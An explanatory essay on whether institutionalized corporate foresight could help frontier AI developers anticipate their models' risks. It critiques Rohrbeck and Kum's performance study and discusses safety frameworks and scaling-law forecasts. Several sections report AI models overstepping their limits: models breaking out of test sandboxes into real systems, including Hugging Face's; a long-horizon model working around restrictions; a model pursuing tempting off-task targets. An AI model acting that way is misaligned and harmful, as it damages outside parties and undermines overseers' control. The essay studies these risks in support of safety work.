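# Whether institutionalized foresight helps AI developers anticipate their own systems' risks

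## What foresight is and how it could help an AI developer

Corporate foresight is a company's organized way of noticing change early, working out what it may lead to, and preparing a response. *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) traces the tradition to the late 1940s. Gaston Berger's school in France and Herman Kahn's work at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, brought it to prominence in the 1950s, and Siemens, Daimler, Deutsche Telekom, Cisco and many other companies later built foresight units. Those units mostly watch for changes outside the company, in customers, rivals and technology. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) also has to anticipate changes in its own models, because some of the changes that matter most to it will come from what its next model can do.

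Foresight is institutionalized when it has standing staff, a schedule, written outputs and a fixed link to decisions. Some AI companies have at least the staff. In March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced an institute that combines its Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests the company's models to find the limits of what they can do, with its researchers on societal and economic effects. The institute also works on forecasting AI progress and has around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether such a unit exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

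### Perceiving, prospecting, probing

Rohrbeck and Kum divide foresight into three steps called perceiving, prospecting and probing. In perceiving, a firm looks for the forces that are changing its surroundings. It especially wants to catch weak signals, which are early and ambiguous signs whose meaning becomes clear only later, before its competitors do. In prospecting, the firm works out what the signals may mean together and what to do about them. Firms do this with analogies, scenarios or backcasting, in which planners start from a future state and reason backward to the steps that would lead there. They also try to judge when to act. In probing, the firm starts a new course of action on a modest scale, such as a prototype, a research project, a customer test or a small internal venture.

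For example, an engineer at an AI developer might notice that a model in training keeps retrying an action after the system refuses it. Colleagues would ask what a model with the same habit would do if it were better at hacking and had a whole weekend to work. The company would then let a dozen employees use the model under close watch and build a first version of a control that can stop it.

Rohrbeck and Kum grade a firm on four levels at each step and take the lowest grade as its overall grade, so excellent scanning doesn't raise the firm's grade if no trials follow. This rule is a sensible assumption rather than a finding. They also label a firm "neurotic" if its foresight practices exceed its needs, reasoning that managers absorbed in the distant future may neglect more immediate concerns.

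Rohrbeck and Gemünden (2011), in *Corporate foresight*, used 19 case studies and 107 interviews to identify three roles that foresight staff can play in a company. The strategist explores new fields of business, and the initiator feeds ideas into product development. The opponent challenges projects already under way, which is mostly what a developer worried about its own model needs.

### Forecasting, evaluation and risk management

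Forecasting is narrower than foresight. A forecaster assigns a probability to a stated event. A hypothetical forecast might give a 30% chance that some AI model will take over a fully updated web browser without human help before July 2027. Once that date arrives, anyone can score the forecast. Foresight also includes thinking of the event, which has to happen before anyone can estimate its probability.

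Evaluation measures a model that already exists. When OpenAI assessed its model Astra in the summer of 2026, it ran ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI worried the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Evaluations can therefore produce surprises, which foresight staff can treat as signals, but the people who design them already have a risk in mind. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests under the heading "measuring known risks".

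Risk management means deciding what to do about a known risk. For example, after OpenAI found that Astra was good at hacking, it opened Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. In practice, risk management and foresight overlap, because setting risk thresholds in advance takes some foresight. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that companies set such thresholds, commit to specific measures at each, and be ready to pause if the measures are missing, so that they prepare for more dangerous systems before those systems exist.

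### How a frontier developer works

A frontier developer first trains a model on a vast body of text and other data. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Testers measure the model throughout, and employees use it before the public does. After release, deployers (organizations that put a model into a product or a working process) start to build on it. Harm can arise well before release, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) matches safeguards to stages. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. For internal use, it tests alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and monitors the model closely. After release, it guards against misuse at scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation for Astra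 and similar models that can block internal use. When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for risk reports, which periodically assess the overall danger from the company's models given its safeguards, and sets rules for outside review.

Developers connect the tests to decisions through frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer says it will require stronger safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, eleven other companies followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on these frameworks. The frameworks differ a good deal. METR, the research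 group that introduced the idea, compared all twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine have capability thresholds, eight have conditions for halting development, and only seven cover elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full abilities so that tests don't understate them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A High model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A Critical model would create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target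 when given only a general goal.

Companies derive their thresholds from threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a particular harm could happen. In the policies that METR compared, the most common threat models cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Fewer companies test for large-scale persuasion or for a model that deceives its developers. If no threat model covers a harm, there is no threshold for it, so no test result will trigger a response to it.

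### Four ways to be surprised

Sometimes the developer never imagined the risk, at least in the practical sense that the idea never reached its tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. Writers on AI safety had for years discussed models that work around restrictions, but the idea had not made its way into OpenAI's tests.

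A developer may also foresee a risk but expect it later than it arrives. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had treated cyberattack as a category of severe risk for years, but it was not monitoring that model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that monitoring had concentrated on the work the company considered most dangerous.

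People also sometimes see a change coming and nobody acts. Rohrbeck and Gemünden cite Kodak, which failed to respond effectively to digital photography. One firm that Rohrbeck and Kum followed, an aircraft maker, did market research but had no systematic way to use the results in strategic decisions. They saw no tangible value in its foresight beyond the documents it produced. More scanning would have done little to help that firm. An AI company would be in the same position if its researchers' warnings went into a report that no one with authority over training had to answer.

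The remaining kind of surprise is a safeguard that people wrongly believe is working. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A good forecast of the models' hacking skill would not have been enough to prevent this, because the company was wrong about its own barriers around the tests. To find such flaws, someone has to attack the barriers on purpose. One incident can also combine several kinds of surprise, as when OpenAI underrated a model and the barriers around its test also failed.

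### The argument for foresight

The case for institutionalized foresight in an AI company rests on four premises.

1. Organized foresight improves anticipation. A company that has it notices more of what is coming, or notices it earlier, than the same company would without it.
2. The benefit carries over from markets, where companies have practiced foresight for decades, to the behavior of a firm's own product.
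3. Warnings reach people who have the authority to change training, safeguards or release.
4. Those people act in time.

If all four premises hold, the developer should suffer fewer harmful surprises. Better anticipation has the most research behind it. Rohrbeck and Kum found that firms whose foresight matched their needs later outperformed their rivals. Even this evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe how the same firm would have done without its foresight unit.

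Applying foresight to AI models rather than markets is the most doubtful step. Unlike a carmaker studying its customers, an AI developer can recreate a situation and run it again. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI simulated the test environment with tempting targets around the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in ordinary use, went for those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But emergent capabilities are hard to anticipate, because they appear in a larger or newer model and were not visible in earlier ones. Developers also have little time. Rohrbeck and Kum allowed seven years for foresight to show results, whereas OpenAI went from suspecting that Astra was Critical to releasing it in four weeks.

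Whether warnings reach the right people depends on who reports to whom. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust that helps govern it has had regular briefings and the power to request outside review of risk reports. Developers also need to act on warnings in time. For its most urgent monitoring alerts, OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Few warnings are that clear-cut, and a concern about next year's model comes with no deadline for a response.

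Foresight can fail at each step from spotting a problem to acting on it, and the losses multiply. Suppose a company will face ten serious problems. Its foresight staff spot six, five of the warnings reach someone with authority, and the company answers three in time, so only half of the correct warnings help. If the staff spotted eight problems instead, the company would answer only one more in time at the same rates.

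### What would count as success

Judging a team's warnings requires counting hits, misses and false alarms, and measuring lead time. A hit is a warning that comes true, a miss is a problem the team didn't warn about, and a false alarm is a warning that doesn't come true. Lead time is the time between a warning and when the response has to be in place. Suppose a team issues ten warnings in a year, six come true, and three other problems occur without warning. The team caught six of nine problems, or 67%, and 40% of its warnings were false alarms. Both figures are needed because a team could catch every problem by warning about everything, or avoid false alarms by never issuing a warning.

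False alarms waste money and try users' patience. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and it tells Astra's users that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. False alarms are also hard to count, because if a company heeds a warning and prevents the harm, the warning later looks much like a false one.

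Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reported that OpenAI warned in late 2025 that future models could reach high cyber capability, after success rates in staged hacking contests rose from 27% in August to 76% in November. The warning came a few months before OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, in February 2026. OpenAI had much less notice of the next threshold. On August 7, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Critical models need safeguards during development, so OpenAI had to respond at once. A developer can still gain time by pausing work, as OpenAI did when it kept its largest reinforcement-learning run on hold until August 28, when stricter security requirements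 were in place.

Rohrbeck and Kum judge foresight by profitability and growth in market value, which suits their definition of it as a set of practices for winning a superior position in future markets. Safety staff need foresight for a different purpose, to prepare for a hazard before it arrives. That preparation can reduce a developer's lead over competitors. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The victims of a failure may also be outsiders, as Hugging Face was, so preventing the harm may not show up in the developer's accounts. Foresight can count as a commercial success even when it makes safety worse. For example, a developer that sees a new capability coming may use the warning to release its product first.

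## Long-run studies of foresight in companies, and whether they carry over to AI developers

The evidence that organized foresight helps companies comes mainly from one study, in which Rohrbeck and Kum questioned managers at large European firms in 2008 and checked how the firms were doing in 2015. Hardly anyone else has compared a firm's foresight with its results years later, so the evidence is only about as strong as this study. The results also may not apply to AI developers, who have to foresee the behavior of their own products, a task the questionnaire didn't cover.

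### How Rohrbeck and Kum graded the firms

Rohrbeck and Kum invited 467 multinational firms with annual revenue above €100 million, in industries including banking, chemicals and retail. Of these, 135 took part. The researchers excluded 52 incomplete or inconsistent responses, which left 83 firms. One manager from innovation, market research, product development or foresight answered for each firm.

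Ten questions measured how much foresight the firm needed. Four covered the complexity of its surroundings, including the number of competitors and the influence of government decisions. Six covered volatility, including how well anyone in the industry could estimate the speed of technological change. Another 35 questions measured the firm's practices in perceiving, prospecting and probing. These covered, for example, whether the firm scanned the political environment, whether its people often challenged basic assumptions, and whether foresight work was linked to research and development.

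Managers answered on a five-point scale. Rohrbeck and Kum averaged the answers for each topic and converted the average to a level. An average below 2 is level 1, from 2 to just under 3 is level 2, from 3 to just under 4 is level 3, and 4 or more is level 4. A firm's need for foresight is the higher of its complexity and volatility levels, because either alone can create that need. Its maturity is its level in the weakest of the three steps. A firm is "vigilant" if its maturity equals its need, "vulnerable" if its maturity is one level short, "in danger" if it is two or more levels short, and "neurotic" if its maturity exceeds its need.

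Rohrbeck and Kum give the example of a carmaker facing the arrival of electric vehicles. It has few competitors and knows who they are, but it can't easily predict the technology. Suppose its manager's four answers on complexity average 1.75 and the six on volatility average 4.3. These averages are rounded down, so complexity is at level 1 and volatility at level 4. The firm's need is the higher of the two, level 4. Averaging the two levels would have hidden the threat. Now suppose the firm reaches level 4 in perceiving and level 3 in prospecting, but its twelve answers on probing average 2.92, which puts it at level 2. The firm's maturity is the lowest of these three levels. At 2, it is two levels below the need, so the firm is in danger.

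If the manager had scored one of the twelve probing questions a point higher, the average would have been 3.0, probing would have reached level 3, and the firm would have been rated only vulnerable. Many real firms must have been this close to a boundary, and no second manager answered the questions as a check on the first.

### What had happened by 2015

In 2008, 62% of the firms had a high or very high need for foresight, but 71% scored only 1 or 2 for the maturity of their foresight practices. About 36% were "vigilant", meaning their foresight matched their need, 16% were "neurotic", meaning they had more than they needed, and the remaining 48% had less than they needed.

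Seven years later, Rohrbeck and Kum found profit figures for 70 of the firms. Only 42 of those were publicly traded, so the market value results come from a much smaller group. To avoid comparing a bank with a retailer, the researchers ranked each firm within its industry and called the top 20% outperformers and the bottom 20% underperformers. For profitability, vigilant firms made up 63% of the outperformers and 24% of the underperformers. No neurotic or in-danger firm was an outperformer.

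They also compared the four groups' average results. The figures below come from the paper and from the chart in Rohrbeck's 2018 talk *Corporate foresight*.

| Group in 2008 | Foresight compared with need | Average profitability in 2015 | Average change in market value, 2008–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Equal | 16% | +75% |
| Vulnerable | One level short | 10% | +38% |
| In danger | Two or more levels short | 9% | −1% |
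| Neurotic | Above need | 10% | −6% |
| All firms | | 12% | +25% |

Vigilant firms were therefore a third more profitable than the average, and their market value grew three times as fast. People often misreport the second figure. Fergnani and Woeffray, in *Why corporate foresight matters according to research*, credit vigilant firms with "200% higher market capitalization", but the growth in market capitalization was 200% higher, not the market capitalization itself. At those rates, two companies each worth €1 billion in 2008 would have grown to €1.75 billion and €1.25 billion, a difference of 40%.

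Schrøder (2018) reports in *Corporate foresight improves company performance* that the neurotic firms' poor results surprised Rohrbeck, who took them as a sign that such firms do neglect the present. But chance or calmer markets could also explain the results. The original sample had only about 13 neurotic firms, and if their share was similar among the 42 listed companies, the −6% figure comes from about seven firms. Neurotic firms also have a lower need for foresight by definition, so they were in calmer markets, which may grow more slowly. The result is therefore a weak basis for telling any company to do less foresight.

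Rohrbeck and Kum also tracked movement between the three performance groups. Among vigilant firms, 40% moved up between 2008 and 2015, 55% stayed where they were, and 5% moved down. Only 9% of the other firms moved up.

### How far to trust the result

Participation was voluntary, and more than two-thirds of the invited firms declined. Those that accepted got a free report comparing them with their peers, which would appeal most to managers who already took foresight seriously. Rohrbeck and Kum also looked for firms that practiced foresight, so they mostly compared better programs with worse ones, and their data can't show much about what a company gains by starting a foresight program.

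Some of the original firms also dropped out. If 36% of 83 firms were vigilant in 2008, 30 firms were. In the analysis of movement between groups, the 5% of vigilant firms that moved down was a single firm, so the analysis included only about 20 vigilant firms. If several of the ten or so missing firms had gone bankrupt, or been sold cheaply after bad years, the record of vigilant firms would look better than it was.

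The groups were small. Rohrbeck and Kum describe ten vigilant firms that were outperformers in 2015, which fits a total of 16 outperformers, and the 24% share of vigilant firms among the underperformers fits four out of 17. If vigilance made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time (Fisher's exact test). But if two of the ten had been graded vulnerable instead, that figure would rise to about 16%, and a single answer can be enough to change a grade. A newspaper column, Inquirer's *Leveraging the power of foresight*, repeats the study's figures and adds that the difference "was not luck", which is more confident than the numbers justify.

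Rohrbeck and Kum called any difference above 15% significant rather than relying on a test of this kind, and defended the rule as common in descriptive studies. With 16 firms in a group, though, two or three firms are enough to produce a gap of 15 percentage points. A single firm can also noticeably change a group's average profitability. In a group of 20 firms with an average of 16%, replacing one typical firm with one that earns 60% would raise the average by more than two points. The rankings compare each firm with its own industry, but the averages mix industries, so a few vigilant firms in high-margin businesses could have raised the average for all the vigilant firms.

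Another problem is that the better-prepared firms were, on average, the weaker performers in 2008. Companies that do unusually badly in one year tend to do better later even if they change nothing. This regression to the mean happens because part of their bad result was bad luck. Suppose a firm's profitability is 5 points below its industry's average, and 40% of such a gap usually remains after seven years. The firm can then expect to be only 2 points below average at the end, a 3-point improvement that foresight did not cause.

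Regression to the mean could explain much of the movement between groups. Weak firms have more room to rise than to fall, and top firms can't rise any further, so if more of the vigilant firms started near the bottom, more of them would have moved up whatever they did.

Regression to the mean can't easily explain where the vigilant firms finished, because it brings weak firms back toward the average but not past it. The vigilant firms ended 4 points above the average, and half of them were outperformers. Of these ten outperformers, four had already been outperformers in 2008, four had been average, and two had been in the bottom group. The case for a real effect of foresight therefore depends heavily on the six firms that climbed to the top.

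Those six companies may have done well for other reasons. Rohrbeck and Kum cite research showing that firms which expect disappointing returns spend more on research and development. A struggling company might hire a new chief executive who cuts costs, doubles the research budget and sets up a foresight unit. If profits are up seven years later, the foresight unit is only one possible cause. The researchers didn't adjust for past performance, research spending, other investments or ownership, and they recommend that future studies do so with larger samples. The timing may also matter, because the survey took place during the financial crisis, and the companies whose shares had fallen furthest in 2008 had the most to regain.

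Rohrbeck and Kum anticipated a different objection, that well-run firms might have both good foresight and good profits without one causing the other. They reasoned that the two should then have gone together in 2008 as well, but firms with better foresight tended to have lower profits that year. This is a good reply to the idea that vigilant firms had been well run all along. It doesn't rule out a recent change of management, because better management also takes years to show up in profits.

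Rohrbeck and Kum also argue that using five tests makes their result more robust. But all five draw on the same firms, so any peculiarity of the sample affects all of them. The fourth test, a set of short case histories, is the most open to hindsight. In one, a vigilant healthcare company had a foresight unit that fed into strategic decisions. It launched malaria-detection apps in emerging countries and rose from the bottom group to the top. In another, a poorly prepared supplier of graphite electrodes failed to see that its main product was becoming a cheap commodity, and it fell from the top to the bottom. Rohrbeck and Kum picked these companies because they had followed the predicted pattern. They left out the vigilant firm that declined and the badly prepared firms that rose, which would have been more instructive. They acknowledge that the histories can't prove causation.

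Profit is also a poor measure of anticipation, because a firm can foresee a change and still lose money on it, or foresee nothing and profit by luck. None of the questions about practices covered whether the firm's earlier warnings had come true. The results also show more about outperforming than about avoiding poor performance, although a safety team mainly wants to avoid bad outcomes. Since 36% of the original sample was vigilant, chance alone would have put about six vigilant firms in each of the outperforming and underperforming groups. There were ten among the outperformers, four more than expected, and four among the underperformers, two fewer than expected.

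Both researchers had a professional interest in foresight. Rohrbeck designed the grading model, and his talk mentions more than 50 workshops with top managers and more than 30 projects to help companies put foresight into practice. Kum advised companies on trend scouting and scenario analysis at the consulting firm Deloitte. These interests don't make the results wrong, but they make an independent replication more valuable. The paper calls its evidence "strong", which is too generous because a handful of lucky or newly well-managed firms would explain the data almost as well as a real benefit from foresight.

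### Other evidence from companies

*The value contribution of strategic foresight* (Rohrbeck and Schwarz, 2013) reports an earlier survey of 77 large multinationals about what they gained from foresight. It concluded that foresight helps firms perceive change, interpret and respond to it, influence other organizations, and learn as organizations. A summary of the survey by Future Screening (2013) breaks down the answers by financial performance. Of the top performers, 42% fully agreed that foresight reduces uncertainty, helps identify opportunities and threats for their products, and encourages discussion of strategy, compared with 21% to 23% of medium performers and 6% to 25% of low performers.

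These figures are managers' opinions, collected at the same time as the data on performance. People at a successful company tend to think well of most of what it does, so they may rate its foresight program highly even if the program doesn't meet the firm's needs. In Rohrbeck and Kum's results for 2008, the strongest performers were less prepared than the weakest, which is a reason to be wary of such opinions.

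Other researchers have looked at scenario planning, in which managers prepare for several possible futures. Companies adopted it long before anyone had tested it. The oil company Shell began using it in the late 1960s and became famous for its response to the jump in oil prices in 1973. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) says that by 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using it.

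The best-known test of scenario planning's effect on company results is by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis, who studied two British industries in 2001. Firms that used scenario planning grew faster and had higher profitability and return on capital. Phadnis and colleagues, whose own experiments concerned experts' judgment rather than company results, point out that successful firms may be more likely to use scenarios. Balarezo and Nielsen's *Scenario planning as organizational intervention* (2017), a review of research on the method, calls the 2001 results "tenuous at best" because the study had a small sample and did not control for other influences. It also notes that the firms using scenarios did worse on some non-financial measures.

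Balarezo and Nielsen found only one other study of scenario planning and company performance, in which Visser and Chermack interviewed senior managers at nine companies in 2009. The managers believed that scenarios had helped. But the sample was very small, the managers were reporting on their own companies, and the companies practiced scenario planning too differently for comparisons to mean much. Balarezo and Nielsen concluded that the evidence didn't support a positive link between scenario planning and performance. Rohrbeck and Kum's paper came out after their review, but it covers foresight in general, so it doesn't directly overturn that conclusion.

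The evidence is thin partly because it is hard to collect. Phadnis and colleagues explain that companies rarely make their strategy methods public, so nobody can assemble data on hundreds of firms over many years. Planners also adapt the methods to their own taste, and a company's results depend on much besides its planning, so a decision can turn out badly even when the planning behind it was good.

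More recent surveys mostly show that managers like foresight. In *Why companies must change their approach to corporate foresight*, Schwarz and Kleine describe a survey of 400 senior executives at some of the world's 2,000 largest companies. Of the companies surveyed, 42% had dedicated foresight units with their own budgets and staff. Nearly all the executives agreed that foresight is very effective for understanding customers' needs (98%) and for finding new customers (99%), but only 43% used it for adaptive, long-term planning. Because almost everyone rated foresight as very effective, those ratings can't be used to tell good programs from bad ones.

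A separate survey bears more directly on anticipation. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *The value of strategic foresight* draws on telephone interviews with 400 executives at large European and American companies. It reports "some evidence" that foresight helped organizations cope with major shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic. But only a third of the executives found their organization's scenario reports helpful for making decisions, so if the programs did help in the pandemic, the written scenarios may not have been the useful part.

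Newer academic work has shifted toward innovation. Wach, Schwarz and von Held (2025), in *Corporate foresight for the benefit of corporates' innovation climate*, surveyed 147 senior managers and found that companies that were good at perceiving and prospecting had a better climate for innovation. Prospecting mattered most, and training managers to think about the future helped only in some cases, such as when prospecting was weak. These results do not show that such companies foresee problems. Linares-Barbero and De La Vega (2025), in *The Impact of Strategic Foresight on Innovation*, reviewed 46 articles and described the research as inconsistent.

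By late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Rohrbeck and Kum's comparison with a new set of companies. Rohrbeck has described a later survey of 200 firms, of which only 25% were vigilant, but it recorded their practices at one point in time and didn't track their results. Fergnani and Woeffray, who strongly favor corporate foresight, cite only Rohrbeck and Kum's study on how foresight affects company performance. So the first premise in the argument for foresight, that organized foresight improves anticipation, is plausible but has only modest support. That support comes from data on profits, from which better anticipation is inferred.

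### Do the findings apply to AI developers?

Even if foresight helps ordinary companies, the second premise, that the benefit carries over to the behavior of a firm's own product, needs a separate argument. One way to start is to grade an AI developer on Rohrbeck and Kum's questionnaire. A frontier developer has only a few close rivals and knows who they are, so it might not score very high on complexity. But AI is changing so fast that it would surely reach level 4 on volatility, which alone would put its need for foresight at level 4.

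To be vigilant, the developer would then have to reach level 4 in perceiving, prospecting and probing. Only 2% of Rohrbeck and Kum's firms did, or about two companies, so at most two of the 30 vigilant firms in the original sample can have had the highest need. The finding that firms perform better when their foresight matches their need therefore comes almost entirely from firms in calmer surroundings. An AI developer with a need of 4 could not be classed as neurotic, because the maturity scale stops at 4. The study therefore offers no evidence that such a company could do too much foresight. The results are mixed for a developer that closed only part of the gap. Vulnerable firms were barely more profitable than firms in danger, at 10% against 9%, though their market value grew much more.

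The questionnaire also covers the wrong things for a safety team. It includes questions about scanning markets, politics, the economy and technology, but none about whether a company has tried to find out how its own product could hurt someone. A developer could therefore score highly for watching its competitors while knowing very little about its next model.

In some ways, though, an AI developer has an easier job than the firms in the study. A food company has to guess from scattered hints what people will want to eat, and its competitors see most of the same hints. An AI developer can test a model while training it, watch its own employees use it, and study records of how customers use earlier models. With this mostly private data, the developer can notice a new ability months before the public does, provided that someone tests for it.

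The developer also has some control over when the change arrives. No carmaker could have postponed the electric car by declining to build one, but an AI company that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model can delay the release, restrict who uses the model, or stop training it. A warning that comes late by ordinary business standards can therefore still be useful. The developer has less of this advantage if a rival is about to release a similar model, and delaying release does not prevent harm from the company's internal use of the model.

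Probing carries over less well to AI developers. A food company might probe by testing a small batch of a new product on a tasting panel, and if people dislike it, the company loses a little money. For an AI developer, the trial itself can do damage, as in the Hugging Face breach. The developer can still start small, but it has to secure the experiment first, a precaution rarely needed in the cases Rohrbeck and Kum describe.

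The difference in speed is even larger. In his talk, Rohrbeck traces how General Electric identified water scarcity as a major trend in 2004, bought two water-treatment companies in 2005 and 2006, and by 2013, nine years after identifying the trend, earned 31% of its operating profit from energy and water. That figure combines the two businesses, so it doesn't show how much water contributed. In the survey that Schwarz and Kleine describe, about 64% of companies planned three to ten years ahead. By contrast, only four weeks passed between OpenAI's first suspicions about Astra and its release, and a foresight team that produced one trend report a year could have missed that period entirely.

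Shell is the favorite example of successful scenario planning, but Balarezo and Nielsen stress that it took Shell years and many attempts before the method had a useful effect on the organization, and that the work needed a great deal of capital, staff and data. Early scenarios failed to change what managers did. The planners had more success once they fitted the scenarios to the particular worries of the managers who would use them. A large AI developer can afford the staff, but it can't count on years of practice before the first serious test. Its foresight staff and the people who run training would do better to build a working relationship before a crisis.

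The financial incentives also differ. In business, a company that fails to look ahead usually loses money itself, as the electrode supplier did when it lost much of its market. The successes that Rohrbeck and Kum list among vigilant firms, such as sugar-free chocolate, mobile payments and car-sharing, all brought in customers. A warning about a dangerous model instead gives managers a reason to delay a sale, often for the benefit of outsiders. Fines, lawsuits and damage to its reputation can make an AI developer bear part of the cost of harming others, but a link between foresight and profit among food companies and banks doesn't show that an AI company will act on warnings that cost it money.

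Feedback also differs, in ways that depend on the type of risk. An AI developer that releases several models a year can check its predictions about their abilities with each release, far more often than a carmaker can check its view of the next decade. But it may get no feedback on its predictions about the worst events. Suppose one developer's practices leave a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year, and another's better foresight halves that risk. The first has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the second has a 90% chance. If neither had one, nobody could tell from the record which developer had better foresight, and managers at both might conclude that their approach was working.

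Near misses can fill part of this gap. A model that escapes from a test environment and does little damage gives the developer information about a worse escape, much as airlines learn from planes that almost collide. But the staff have to notice the near miss, record it and judge how bad it could have been. They also have to assume that small failures resemble large ones. A team could become good at predicting minor misbehavior and still fail to anticipate a new kind of attack.

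There are also too few frontier developers to repeat Rohrbeck and Kum's study with them. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, and the top 20% of them is about two, so the study would compare two companies with two others. Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Before each training run, a developer's foresight staff could write down which new abilities and kinds of misuse they expect, and how likely they think each is. After testing and release, someone outside the team could score these forecasts against what happened and compare the score with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that the next model will improve as much as the last one did.

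A developer could go further by first introducing a foresight practice in a randomly chosen half of its product teams, then comparing how many problems each half failed to foresee. This would provide the control group that Rohrbeck and Kum lacked. It would still reveal little about catastrophes, but it would measure anticipation directly, and a company that releases models every few months wouldn't have to wait seven years for results.

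## Predicting capabilities from scale and from trends

The simplest forecast of a new AI model is that it will continue the pattern of earlier ones. A developer can train a series of small models and extrapolate to a large one, or plot the test results of past models against time and extend the line. Both methods predict some quantities well. It is harder to use those quantities to predict a particular ability, such as breaking into a company's network, early enough to prepare for it.

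### Forecasting a model before training it

In pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. Testers give the model text it hasn't seen, note the probability it assigned to each token that came next, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 25% would have a loss of 1.39.

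Loss falls remarkably steadily as developers spend more computation on training. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues showed this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A common way to write the relationship is:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. E is the loss that would remain no matter how much computation the developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The developer estimates E, A and α from small models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, who left out E, found that α was about 0.05, so ten times as much computation cut the loss by about 11%.

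Suppose a developer trains three small models with 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 operations, using the recipe it plans to use for a large one. The part of the loss above the irreducible loss E is 1.00, 0.89 and 0.79, so each tenfold increase in operations multiplies it by 0.89. The developer should therefore expect about 0.63 for a model trained with 10^25 operations. If the large model's figure is 0.70, the engineers have reason to look for a fault in the training run.

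OpenAI made this kind of forecast for GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the computation. But the report also says that extrapolation failed on a test of judging whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on this test until GPT-4 abruptly reversed the trend.

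Loss is a poor guide to any single ability because it is an average over every kind of text. Suppose one token in a million depends on knowing how to exploit a certain kind of software flaw. If the old model gave those tokens a 1% probability and a new model gives them 90%, the new model is far better at exploiting that flaw, but the improvement lowers its average loss by less than 0.00001.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

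*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) argues that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict an emergent ability, because the smaller models lack it. In one example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems across several orders of magnitude of computation, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. A developer that had tested only the smaller versions would have expected another score near zero.

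Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has 20 independent steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will get the whole answer right about 1% of the time (0.8^20). At 90% per step it succeeds about 12% of the time, and at 99% about 82%. The improvement looks steady if researchers grade each step, but if they grade only complete answers, the model seems to go from being unable to do the task to usually succeeding.

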